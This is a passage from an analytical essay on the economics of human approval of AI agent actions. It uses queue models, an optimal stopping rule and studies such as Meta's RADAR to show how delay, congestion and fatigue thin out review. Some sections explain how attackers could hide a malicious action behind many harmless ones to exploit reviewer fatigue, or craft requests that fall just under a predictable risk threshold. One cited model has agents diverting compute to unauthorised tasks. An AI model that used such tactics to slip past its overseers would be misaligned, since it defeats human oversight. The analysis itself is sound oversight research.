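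The gains are mostly self-reported, and the sample contains only successes, so a company that dropped its approvals and then suffered a disastrous error would be unlikely to appear in it. The gains also reflect how much work the AI took over, so they don't isolate the cost of waiting. For example, one financial services company kept people refining and checking its marketing content and still cut the time to produce a campaign from seven weeks to six hours.

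### How much review the same task needs

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, provide a better comparison, because they gave 16 AI systems the same 750 clinical audits. One audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system states how confident it is in its answer, and answers below a chosen level of confidence go to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

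reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review

The researchers used half the cases to choose the confidence level and the other half to test it. They accepted an arrangement only if they could be 95 per cent confident that it was at least 76 per cent reliable, assuming that reviewers get 90 per cent of their cases right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy working alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent, but GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases to qualify, compared with 29.6 per cent for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was better at giving low confidence to its wrong answers, so reviewers spent less of their time on answers that were already right.

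The size of the difference is uncertain. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 also had equal accuracy, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did, yet 61.9 per cent of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9 per cent of MiniMax's. Qwen could not be set to meet the target exactly, and the nearest available confidence level sent far more cases to review than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

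Their figures also give a price for reviewing everything. With Sonnet 5, the estimated reliability was:

0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856

Reviewing every audit would raise accuracy to 90 per cent, the rate assumed for the reviewers. For 1,000 audits, that means 704 more reviews and 44 more correct results. At $2 a review, each extra correct result costs $32, and it would cost more if clinicians did the reviewing. That is well worth paying if a wrong audit could harm a patient, but not if somebody would catch the mistake the next day anyway.

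All this depends on how accurately people review. Xue, Chatrath and Zhu point out in *Introducing READY* that none of the arrangements tested could exceed 90 per cent reliability when reviewers were assumed to be right 90 per cent of the time. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still meet the target if reviewers were right only 67.7 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4's requires 80.5 per cent. If pressure to hurry cut reviewers' accuracy from 90 to 75 per cent, GPT-5.4's arrangement would no longer meet the target, even if people reviewed as many cases as before.

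### A 30-minute wait

Suppose the booking company's agent waits 30 minutes for permission to change the database, and the engineer spends two of those minutes on the review. Everyone's time costs $60 an hour.

| Part of the cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Two minutes of review | $2 |
| Reloading a long session after cache expiry | $1 to $2 |
| A colleague who sits idle until the change is made | $30 |
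| A colleague who can do other work | Almost nothing |

The total is about $34 if a colleague sits idle and about $4 if not. Many cases fall in between, such as when a colleague loses five minutes switching to another task and back, which costs the company $5. If three colleagues can do nothing else while they wait, their idle time costs the company $90.

When the colleague is idle, cutting the review from two minutes to one saves $2, half of it the engineer's time and half the colleague's. Starting the same two-minute review after a three-minute wait would save the company $25. The delay gives the company a strong reason to get requests to a reviewer sooner, but only a weak reason to shorten this review unless other requests are waiting behind it.

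The computing cost is too small to affect a decision about one database change, but it could matter to an administrator if rebuilding caches accounts for nearly a third of the bill.

The reviewer's labour is also cheap for one request, but 500 two-minute reviews a day cost $1,000. This expense gives managers a reason to require fewer approvals, even if nobody has to wait for one.

When delay is expensive, an individual review can come under pressure, because every further minute adds to the loss. This is most plausible when the person waiting has nothing else to do, or during an outage, when customers can't book until the agent's repair goes through. Deadlines can create the same pressure suddenly. If the company releases new software at five o'clock, a half-hour wait at noon may do no harm, but the same wait at a quarter to five postpones the release until the next day.

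## How approval queues grow

A slow review delays the request under review and every request behind it. For the booking company's single database change, cutting a two-minute review to one minute saved $2. When other requests are waiting, a similar cut can shorten each one's wait by most of an hour.

An approval queue has an arrival rate, the number of requests that come in per hour, and a service rate, the number a reviewer can decide per hour when working without a break. The arrival rate divided by the service rate gives the utilisation, the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming requests take up.

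An organisation largely determines how quickly approval requests arrive when it decides which actions need approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, programs that pick out the actions a person must approve. One sends the reviewer five actions a day and the other sends 500. The paper mainly argues that the second guard can produce worse outcomes because it wears out the reviewer it relies on. But even a reviewer who never tired would have a queue under the second guard. At five minutes each, five reviews take 25 minutes, while 500 take almost 42 hours, more than five people can do in an eight-hour day.

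### Little's law

The estimate of when paused agents fill a server's memory relied on Little's law. The same law applies to approval requests:

average number of pending requests = arrival rate × average time from request to decision

If ten requests arrive per hour and each takes half an hour from request to decision, five are pending on average. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* points out that people sometimes count only the items in the queue and sometimes include those being served. The law holds either way, as long as the time covers the same stages as the count.

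Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) explains that the law holds for any pattern of arrivals, any mix of short and long reviews, any number of reviewers and any order of service, provided the system is stable. A company can therefore use it to monitor the average wait without timing any decisions. If the company receives 20 requests an hour and has 40 pending on average, requests wait an average of two hours for a decision. To predict the wait, the company also needs to know how much the gaps between requests and the review times vary.

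### One reviewer, five minutes per request

The simplest model has one reviewer, requests that arrive independently at random moments, and review times that vary widely around their average. Let *λ* be the arrival rate, *μ* the service rate and *W* the average time from request to decision. The average wait follows in four steps:

1. By Little's law, a new request finds *λW* others pending on average.
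2. Each of those takes 1/*μ* of an hour on average, and so does the new request itself, so *W* = (*λW* + 1)/*μ*.
3. Solving for *W* gives *W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*), the result that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also reach.
4. Subtracting the request's own review time, 1/*μ*, leaves the wait before the review begins.

average wait = utilisation / (service rate − arrival rate)

Step 2 counts a half-finished review as if it still needed the full average review time. This is correct if review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short, a few are long, and the time already spent does not help predict the time remaining. The formula also requires that the reviewer is always available, that nobody withdraws a request, and that the arrival rate stays below the service rate long enough for the queue to settle.

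A reviewer who needs five minutes per request has a service rate of 12 an hour.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review | Average number pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 115 minutes | 23 |

Going from 10 requests an hour to 11 adds a tenth to the work but more than doubles the wait. At 12 an hour, the queue never reaches a stable length. Requests queue even when the reviewer has time to spare overall, because a reviewer can't use a quiet quarter of an hour in the morning to handle requests that arrive in the afternoon. The less spare time the reviewer has, the longer each chance backlog takes to clear.

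An engineer who can spend only half of each hour on approvals decides about six requests an hour, not 12, so even the first row of the table, which is comfortable at 12, would be an overload.

If the reviewer who receives 11 requests an hour cuts the review time from five minutes to three, the service rate rises to 20 an hour and the average wait drops from 55 minutes to 3.7. The average number of pending requests falls from 11 to 1.2. The total pause shrinks by about 53 minutes. Only two of those minutes come from the shorter review, and the rest come from the shorter queue. At 6 requests an hour, the same cut would shorten the wait by less than four minutes. Reviewers therefore have a much stronger temptation to hurry when the queue is busy, even if the requests are identical.

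### When missed errors come back

The calculation above leaves out the errors that a three-minute review misses. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI output and later has to repair the errors it let through. They count the repair as part of the time a task takes, so most tasks are quick and a few are very long. For this they use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which allows any distribution of review times:

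average wait = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × average time per request

Here *v* is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average, so it measures how much the times vary. The exponential distribution has *v* = 1, which gives the simpler formula again. If every review took exactly five minutes, *v* would be zero and the wait would be half as long as in the exponential case.

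Suppose that the three-minute review lets through an extra error in one request out of 40, and that each error takes the reviewer an hour to repair. The average time per request is then 3 + 60/40 = 4.5 minutes, still less than five. But *v* rises to about 4.8, so the average wait is 61 minutes, compared with 55 when the reviewer spent five minutes on every request. Bartolucci and Vivo use the term "variance wedge" for this effect, in which the queue grows even though the average request takes less of the reviewer's time. In their own example, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, yet tasks wait longer unless the manual system would be busy more than about 76 per cent of the time.

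Bartolucci and Vivo's model is theoretical, and they chose its parameters for illustration. The waiting time it predicts accounts for missed errors only if the same team has to repair them. They warn that a process looks more efficient than it is if customers, auditors or other teams absorb the repairs. When most of the harm falls outside the company, the three-minute review does shorten the queue, and the company's own waiting times would not show the harm.

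### Several reviewers

A company can also shorten the queue by adding people. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, uses the standard formula for this case. SARC is a design for software that checks an agent's actions against declared rules, and one of its components sends certain actions to human operators. With *c* reviewers sharing a queue:

average wait = chance that all reviewers are busy / (*c* × service rate − arrival rate)

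The numerator comes from the Erlang C formula, which grew out of Agner Krarup Erlang's work on telephone exchanges. For two reviewers, the formula reduces to 2*u*²/(1 + *u*), where *u* is the utilisation. With 11 requests an hour and two reviewers who each take five minutes per request, *u* is 0.458, the chance that both are busy is 0.288, and the average wait is 0.288/(24 − 11) of an hour, or 1.3 minutes.

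So at 11 requests an hour, a company can get rid of most of the wait in several ways:

| Change | Average wait | Average time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Cut the review to three minutes | 3.7 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Add a second reviewer | 1.3 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Halve the number of requests | 4.2 minutes | 9.2 minutes |

Adding a second reviewer cuts the total waiting time slightly more than hurrying each review does, and each request still gets its five minutes. If the reviewer earns $60 an hour and each minute a colleague sits idle costs a dollar, the hire pays for itself when more than about one request in ten leaves somebody idle. Hurrying is attractive because it saves nearly as much and adds nothing to the payroll.

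Besanson argues that a company with a saturated queue gains more from halving the requests than from adding staff, and proposes doing so by making the agent aware of the rules when it plans. Which option shortens the wait more depends on the size of the team. With one reviewer, adding a second helps more than halving the requests, as the table shows. But when five reviewers share 55 requests an hour, adding a sixth cuts the average wait from 9.6 minutes to 1.6, while halving the requests cuts it to about 11 seconds.

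### Pooling

Reviewers who share one queue get through it faster than the same people with separate queues, because nobody sits idle while a request waits for a colleague. Two reviewers with separate queues and 10 requests an hour each would keep requests waiting 25 minutes on average. If they pool the same requests, the wait is 11 minutes. The Erlang C formula gives these average waits for larger pools, still at five minutes per review:

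| Reviewers sharing one queue | 10 requests per hour for each reviewer | 11 requests per hour for each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 2 | 11 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 5 | 3.7 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| 10 | 1.5 minutes | 4.3 minutes |

Ten reviewers in a pool can each be busy 92 per cent of the time and still start on most requests within a few minutes. Large organisations can therefore review requests without hurrying at workloads that would overwhelm a small team.

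The gain from pooling reviewers depends on their being interchangeable. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the cases an AI system passes to people as one pooled queue and assumes a uniform group of experts to keep the explanation simple, but real reviewers differ. If the booking company added its web designers to the pool for database changes, the wait would fall, but the designers might not recognise a dangerous command. A shared queue also gives more requests to whoever finishes fastest.

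### Waits that outlast the deadline

In Besanson's model, the rule for what needs approval determines the arrival rate, so he treats writing the rule and staffing the queue as one decision. To test whether staffing is adequate, he compares the average wait with the reversibility window, the time within which the action can still be undone without growing costs. If the wait is longer, human approval is formally in place but ineffective. SARC then requires the system to refuse the action, because letting it through would remove the approval step when reviewers are overloaded.

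His worked example is a purchase order of €50,000 or more, with a ten-minute limit for a decision. With one reviewer, five-minute reviews and 6 requests an hour, the average wait is five minutes, well inside the limit, but the simple queue formula implies that about 37 per cent of requests would take more than ten minutes from arrival to decision. The true share would be somewhat lower, because refusing late requests shortens the queue for the others. Even so, at a moderate workload the software would refuse many legitimate requests, and a company that adopted this rule would soon have a reason to raise the €50,000 threshold.

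### Why many agents make it worse

The calculations so far assume that requests arrive independently. Agents' requests often don't, because one person or one scheduled job can start many agents at the same moment. If ten agents ask for approval together and the reviewer is free, the first waits no time and the tenth waits 45 minutes. If such groups of ten arrive at random but the total is still 6 requests an hour, the average wait is 50 minutes, compared with five when requests arrive singly. The reviewer is idle half the time in both cases.

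For less regular clustering, Bartolucci and Vivo give Kingman's approximation, which replaces (1 + *v*) in the earlier formula with the variability of the gaps between arrivals plus the variability of the review times. Independent arrivals have a variability of 1. If clustering raises this to 5, the wait at 10 requests an hour rises from 25 minutes to about 75. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts around deadlines and product releases, when delay also costs most.

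During a burst, requests can arrive faster than the reviewer can decide them, and the formulas for a settled queue no longer apply. If 20 requests arrive in an hour and the reviewer decides 12, 8 are left over. If new requests then arrive at 6 an hour, the reviewer needs another 80 minutes to clear the backlog. According to Reid and colleagues, one failure that can arise when many agents interact is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

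An agent that is waiting for approval usually can't send another request, which slows the queue's growth. If a company runs 15 agents and ten are paused, only five can add to the queue. The queue for a small, fixed group of agents is therefore shorter than the formulas suggest, but most of the agents are idle. This effect disappears if the agents turn to other tasks while they wait, or if people respond to a paused agent by starting another.

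### Meta's review backlog

Code review at the technology company Meta is a measured example. A code change cannot normally go into use until a reviewer accepts it, although the process differs somewhat from an approval gate because the change's author can start on something else while it waits. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that over one year the number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent and the amount of significant code in each change submitted by people rose by 105.9 per cent. They attribute more than 80 per cent of the growth in volume to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though they don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes awaiting review.

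With 50 per cent more changes, each twice as large, each developer produces about three times as much code. If review time grew in proportion to the code, a team that had been using only a third of its review capacity would now be slightly over capacity. Reviewers may well read machine-written code faster than this assumes, or less thoroughly. Changes have also grown outside Meta. The newsletter Engineering Enablement reports that its publisher, DX, found a 64 per cent increase in median change size in its own data.

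### How RADAR decides what can skip human review

Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a person. It first sorts changes by who or what wrote them, because the requirements differ by author.

| Author of the change | Main requirements | Human review if the change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script that Meta has vetted | None for the individual change | None |
| AI tool with a good record | Among the safest 50% by predicted risk; approved by an AI reviewer | None |
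| Other AI tools | Among the safest 20%; approved by an AI reviewer | None |
| Human developer | Among the safest 5% by default; approved by an AI reviewer; suitable author and files | Afterwards, or none if it also meets stricter criteria |

The predicted risk is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident, a failure in the live service. The AI reviewer reads the code and can accept a change only if every part falls into a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A change goes to a person if it shows any sign of a security flaw, a logic error or a major restructuring, or if it involves open-source code or code subject to financial reporting rules.

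Meta keeps a record for each set of instructions followed by its agent that edits code in bulk. A set qualifies only if it caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reversed or rejected its changes. Each set has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Changes from AI tools also go in after a delay, during which a person can reject them.

Each organisation within Meta can set its own risk threshold. One of them effectively skips the risk score for machine-written changes and relies on the AI reviewer. This puts the decision about how much human review to require close to the people whose work is waiting.

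### Speed, reversals and incidents

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use, at up to 25,000 reviews a day. Adams and colleagues report that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35 per cent lower for changes reviewed by RADAR than for those reviewed by humans. They also report that the median time from publication to completion fell by "over 330%". That can't be right, since a 100 per cent reduction would bring the time to zero. Engineering Enablement reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70 per cent.

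Developers reversed the changes RADAR handled at a third of the rate of other changes, and production incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures are reassuring about the system as a whole, but they are weak evidence of whether an automated reviewer works better than a person. RADAR handles the changes that Meta predicts will be safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Meta could isolate the reviewer's effect by assigning eligible changes at random to RADAR or to people, but Adams and colleagues note that they did not do this. They add that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

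Meta also relaxed one risk threshold, from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent. RADAR's approval rate was 60.31 per cent afterwards. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate, and they report reversals and incidents only for the whole period, so their figures can't show how much the looser threshold increased speed or risk.

### Do the data fit the queue models?

The models predict that waits lengthen when work grows faster than the capacity to review it. The falling share of Meta's reviews completed within 24 hours is consistent with this, but Adams and colleagues don't report reviewers' utilisation, so their data can't show whether waits rise as steeply near full capacity as the formula implies. RADAR's speed doesn't test the formula either, because a change that never enters the human queue avoids the wait, whatever determines its length.

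A better test would be to measure what happens to the changes that people still review. Suppose a reviewer gets 11 requests an hour. Half take two minutes on average, and the other half take eight. If software takes over the easy half, it removes only a fifth of the work, but by the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula the average wait for the rest falls from 75 minutes to 22. Removing low-risk requests could therefore reduce the pressure on difficult reviews by more than the hours saved suggest. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that RADAR may have changed the queue for the remaining changes, but they don't measure this effect.

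*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of code changes with AI. By April 2026 the number of changes had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The time a change took, measured at the 90th percentile, rose during 2025 to a peak near 66 hours and then fell.

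The recovery came because a smaller share of changes went through human review, not because human review got faster. For changes on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment, the same threshold rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The share of changes with a written human comment dropped from about 39 per cent to 21 per cent, and the share that any person reviewed dropped from 89 per cent to 68 per cent. Over the same period, the share with an automated review rose from 19 per cent to 84 per cent.

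Reviewers seem to have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. There were 3.1 times as many changes, and 21 per cent of them received comments, which is about 1.7 times the original number of commented reviews. Since there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, each commented on only slightly more changes than before. He and colleagues also measured this directly and found that the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

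This is good evidence that human review became thinner as the queue grew, but weaker evidence that the queue was the cause. The company was adopting automated reviewers anyway, and may have relied less on human review because it trusted them. The changes that still drew comments in 2026 were probably harder than average, so they would have been slow to review even with a shorter queue. He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of changes that developers reversed, although this measure misses errors that surface later or that nobody traces back to the change.

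Giving reviewers an AI assistant doesn't necessarily shorten the queue. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people, 82 per cent of whom had used AI to review code. Those who had were slightly more likely to report difficulty with the volume of reviews. This may be because overloaded reviewers turn to AI. But an assistant that only adds comments gives the reviewer more to read without reducing the rate at which requests arrive, whereas RADAR removes requests from the human queue.

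## How the price of delay shortens a review

Hurrying a review saves far more time when other requests are waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo use their queue model to calculate how much a reviewer would hurry. The reviewer in the model never tires or gets careless, and weighs each extra minute of checking against the errors it could catch. Any loss of scrutiny in the model therefore comes only from the price of delay.

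### When to stop checking

The rule depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that a request contains an error, which the reviewer judges at a first glance
- *K*, the loss if the error gets through
- *k*, the reviewer's checking skill, or how quickly checking finds errors
- *c*, the price of a minute of the reviewer's time, including the delay it causes to other requests

Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the easiest errors turn up first, so that an error survives *r* minutes of checking with probability e^(−*kr*). If *k* is 0.5, each minute finds 39 per cent of the errors that remain. The reviewer wants to minimise the cost of the time plus the expected loss:

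total cost = *c* × *r* + *K* × *p* × e^(−*kr*)

The best length follows in three steps:

1. A little more checking costs *c* per minute and reduces the expected loss by *kKp* × e^(−*kr*) per minute. The benefit shrinks as the review goes on, because fewer errors are left to find.
2. The reviewer should stop when the two are equal: *c* = *kKp* × e^(−*kr*).
3. Solving for the length gives *r* = (1/*k*) × ln(*kKp*/*c*).

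If *c* is at least *kKp*, even the first second of checking costs more than it is worth, and the reviewer approves the request without examining it. *Counting the Bandages* reaches the same rule and traces it to Koopman's search theory, which is about how long to look for something that may not be there.

Suppose *k* is 0.5 per minute, a missed error costs the company $1,000, and 2 per cent of requests contain an error. Then *kKp* is $10 a minute.

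| Price of a minute | Length of review | Errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 3.2 minutes | 80% | 4 |
| $5 | 1.4 minutes | 50% | 10 |
| $10 | None | None | 20 |

The first minute of checking prevents an expected loss of $7.87, the second $4.77, the third $2.90 and the fourth $1.76. The reviewer therefore stops early in the fourth minute if delay costs $2 a minute, and during the second minute if it costs $5.

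Each time the price of delay doubles, the review gets 1.4 minutes shorter, whatever its original length. That makes little difference to a 20-minute review but cuts a three-minute one nearly in half.

The rule also implies that a better agent doesn't necessarily lead to fewer missed errors. If delay costs $5 a minute, a reviewer would spend 2.8 minutes on each request from an agent that errs 4 per cent of the time, and 1.4 minutes if the agent errs 2 per cent of the time. In both cases, 1 per cent of requests end in a missed error. The better agent saves time, but missed errors become rarer only once its error rate falls below 1 per cent, at which point the reviewer stops checking altogether.

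### How the queue sets the price

An extra minute of review delays every request in the queue and any that arrive before it clears. Suppose each review takes five minutes, the reviewer costs $1 a minute, and one request in ten leaves a colleague idle, also at $1 a minute. The average cost of delay is then 10 cents a minute per request.

At 6 requests an hour, an extra minute on one review adds an average of 1.5 minutes to the combined wait of the other requests, and that minute costs $1.25 in total. At 11 requests an hour, it adds an average of 71.5 minutes and costs $8.25.

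At $8.25, the rule calls for a review of only 23 seconds. But if reviews took 23 seconds, there would hardly be a queue, and the price would fall again. The price and the length of review therefore have to be solved together, so that each is consistent with the other. For identical requests with the values above, the results are:

| Requests per hour | Price of a minute | Length of review | Errors caught |
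|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1.20 | 4.2 minutes | 88% |
| 11 | $1.55 | 3.7 minutes | 85% |
| 20 | $2.86 | 2.5 minutes | 71% |
| 30 | $4.17 | 1.7 minutes | 58% |
| 60 | $6.36 | 0.9 minutes | 36% |

The average wait before review stays below seven minutes in every row. A manager who monitors only the queue would see one reviewer coping well with ten times as much work, and would not see that the catch rate had fallen by more than half.

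### When risky requests arrive together

Congestion can also reduce checking when the number of requests stays the same but more of them are risky. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same arrival rate and the same reviewing capacity:

| | Ordinary workload | Riskier workload |
|---|---|---|
| Price of reviewer's time | 0.426 | 1.316 |
| Lowest error probability that gets any review | 10.6% | 32.9% |
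| Average wait | 0.75 hours | 1.76 hours |

Risky requests take longer to check, and more of their errors get past the reviewer and need repair. The extra checking and repair lengthen the queue and raise the price of delay, so the reviewer spends less time on any given request. Under the stopping rule, a request with an even chance of containing an error would get 46 minutes of review with the ordinary workload and 13 minutes with the riskier one. The reviewer would catch 34 per cent of the errors in such requests, down from 79 per cent.

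These are again model results with illustrative values, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact figures. For example, the price formula includes the arrival rate as an extra factor, which here has the same effect as reducing the cost of waiting by a quarter.

Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods often bring riskier work, as at the end of a financial quarter or during an urgent legal review. Their comparison changes only the risk, so it leaves out the added pressure of more requests. They also warn that a predictable threshold helps attackers, who can design requests that look just safe enough to escape review. Checking some low-risk requests at random would make this harder.

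### Missed errors return as work

Under the riskier workload, the team spends less time reviewing a request of any given risk, but it also has to repair the errors it misses, so the average human time per task rises from 0.67 to 0.83 hours. The extra work lengthens the queue, which raises the price of time and shortens reviews further.

This loop can have more than one equilibrium. The same team with the same work might settle into careful reviews and a short queue, or into hasty reviews and many repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested solution, which a team that starts with a light workload would reach. They don't model how a team might move from one equilibrium to the other.

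Whether a shorter review saves time overall depends on how common errors are. Suppose, as before, that each missed error takes the reviewer an hour to repair. If 10 per cent of requests contain an error, further checking saves more time than it takes until the review reaches 2.2 minutes, so stopping sooner adds to the team's workload on average. If 2 per cent contain an error, each minute of checking saves at most 0.6 minutes of repair, so a shorter review saves time on average.

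### When other people bear the loss

The stopping rule gives the best review length for whoever bears the loss *K*. If a missed error costs the booking company $1,000 and its customers another $9,000, the full loss is $10,000, and using that figure for *K* changes the best length considerably.

| Price of a minute | Review that suits the company | Review that counts the full loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 3.2 minutes, catches 80% | 7.8 minutes, catches 98% |
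| $5 | 1.4 minutes, catches 50% | 6.0 minutes, catches 95% |
| $10 | None | 4.6 minutes, catches 90% |

When delay costs $5 a minute, the company saves an average of $14 per request by reviewing for 1.4 minutes instead of six, after allowing for its own losses from missed errors, but its customers lose an average of $81.

The outside loss also changes which requests deserve any review. At the same price, the company ignores requests with less than a 1 per cent chance of error, but the full loss justifies checking any request with more than a 0.1 per cent chance. The company therefore skips the requests between those thresholds, although they aren't safe enough for its customers.

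Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this argument to the whole economy. They expect the cost of automating work to fall quickly as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it stays tied to scarce human time and experience. More and more tasks then become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm will deploy agents on these tasks anyway if its own share of the likely damage is smaller than the cost of checking.

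In the model by Catalini and colleagues, firms spend more on verification when they face more liability, and they cut it to the minimum if they bear none of the damage. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms also underinvest because one firm's checking produces tools and knowledge that benefit other firms.

The incentive Catalini and colleagues describe is real, but their model probably exaggerates how much unverified work is harmful. It counts only verified agent work as productive, so an unreviewed spelling correction adds nothing to output even if it is right. By the stopping rule, leaving low-risk work unchecked can be the best choice for everyone. The model also multiplies the cost of verification by the time it takes to learn whether the work was right, because the reviewer remains responsible until then. For many approvals, though, a five-minute check costs the same whether a failure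 would appear tomorrow or next year. The paper gives no data on how much firms verify, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

If losses to others are the problem, liability could correct it. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), the amount of checking that is best for a company is also best for society when the expected penalty for a missed error equals the damage to others. If a missed error costs the booking company's customers $9,000 and auditors discover one in ten, the company would have to pay $90,000 for each one they find. A small company might be unable to pay that much, and then the incentive would be too weak.

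However, more verification doesn't always make society better off. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose agents may divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks. If all firms spend more on verification, wages rise and the agents' useful work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the reduction in diversion. Moving money from AI capacity to verification can still raise welfare in the model if firms do it together. Verification in the model changes how agents behave rather than filtering their requests, so the result applies only loosely to approval gates.

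### Delay is visible every day

A company could also underestimate its own losses, because the time saved by hurrying shows up sooner than the extra errors. Suppose a reviewer handles 20 requests a day and cuts each review from 3.2 minutes to 1.4. That saves 36 minutes on the first day. Missed errors rise from an average of one every two and a half weeks to one a week, but there is still a 37 per cent chance of a week without any, down from 67 per cent.

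Showing that short reviews are safe takes a long time. *Counting the Bandages* uses a standard rule that about 3/*q* audits in a row must find nothing wrong before one can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below *q*. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of approved requests contain an error, the company would have to audit about 300 of them, or 15 days' work. For 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000, or 150 days' work.

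Even this assumes that auditors recognise every error straight away. A wrong database command may fail at once, but a security flaw can stay hidden until somebody exploits it. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can become overwhelmed long before any specific failure gets past them.

A reviewer's own experience can also be misleading. When delay costs $5 a minute, the reviewer in the example catches half of all errors and so finds errors in 1 per cent of requests. If the reviewer takes 1 per cent to be the agent's true error rate, checking will no longer seem worthwhile under the stopping rule. Reviewers find fewer errors in shorter reviews, which makes the agent look safer and seems to justify even shorter reviews.

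An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* shows how much a mistaken belief about the error rate can affect a review. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial reports, each with nine figures it could look up. The prompt valued each lookup at three minutes and each missed error at ten hours. Thirty per cent of the reports contained an error. When the prompt gave this rate, no errors got through. When it gave the rate as 3 per cent, the reviewer looked up seven fewer figures on average, and 22.5 per cent of the reports went out with a wrong figure.

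When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing in 96 per cent of reviews, rather than following the smooth curve of the stopping rule. The switch came at an error rate between 2 and 5 per cent, close to the 4.5 per cent at which a full check paid for itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a mathematical model of workers who can delegate tasks to AI and choose how much to verify. If people behave this way, a small rise in the price of time could end review suddenly instead of shortening it slightly. But the experiment tested only one AI model, with the costs written into its prompt, and it varied the error rate rather than the price of time.

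### Calculation or fatigue?

A tired reviewer can miss errors even when delay costs nothing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this with 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A program scores the risk of each action and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, after which their reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

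| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to a person lets more dangerous actions through than sending about two-thirds of them. The high failure rates partly reflect the difficult test set and a weak scoring program. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. If the program sends 88 per cent of routine actions for review, an attacker who hides a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones has a 40 per cent chance of getting it approved. If the program sends only 26 per cent, the chance is zero until the attacker uses about 100 harmless actions.

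The result follows from an assumed fatigue curve that isn't based on measurements of people, so the simulation can't show what share would be safest in a real company. The paper proposes a human study to measure the curve.

Sending fewer requests to a person helps in both models because it shortens the queue and reduces fatigue. Other remedies would work in only one model. Adding a second reviewer who takes half the requests, while the first still handles as many as before, would lower the price of time but not reduce fatigue. A rest would help a tired reviewer but lengthen the queue.

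To tell the causes apart, a company would need to record several things for each request:

- how long the reviewer actively examined it
- how many other requests were waiting, and what their delay cost
- how many requests the reviewer had already decided that day
- how risky it looked
- whether the reviewer caught an error, for requests in which the company had planted one

A reviewer who deliberately shortens reviews when requests are waiting should return to longer ones as soon as the queue clears, while a tired reviewer would need a break first. The deliberate reviewer should also keep giving more time to riskier requests, whereas fatigue might weaken attention to all of them. The best test would show the same requests to different reviewers with a random number of other requests waiting, so that queue length is unrelated to how tired the reviewers are.

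The available data fall well short of this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last. The change followed each person's experience rather than the calendar, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

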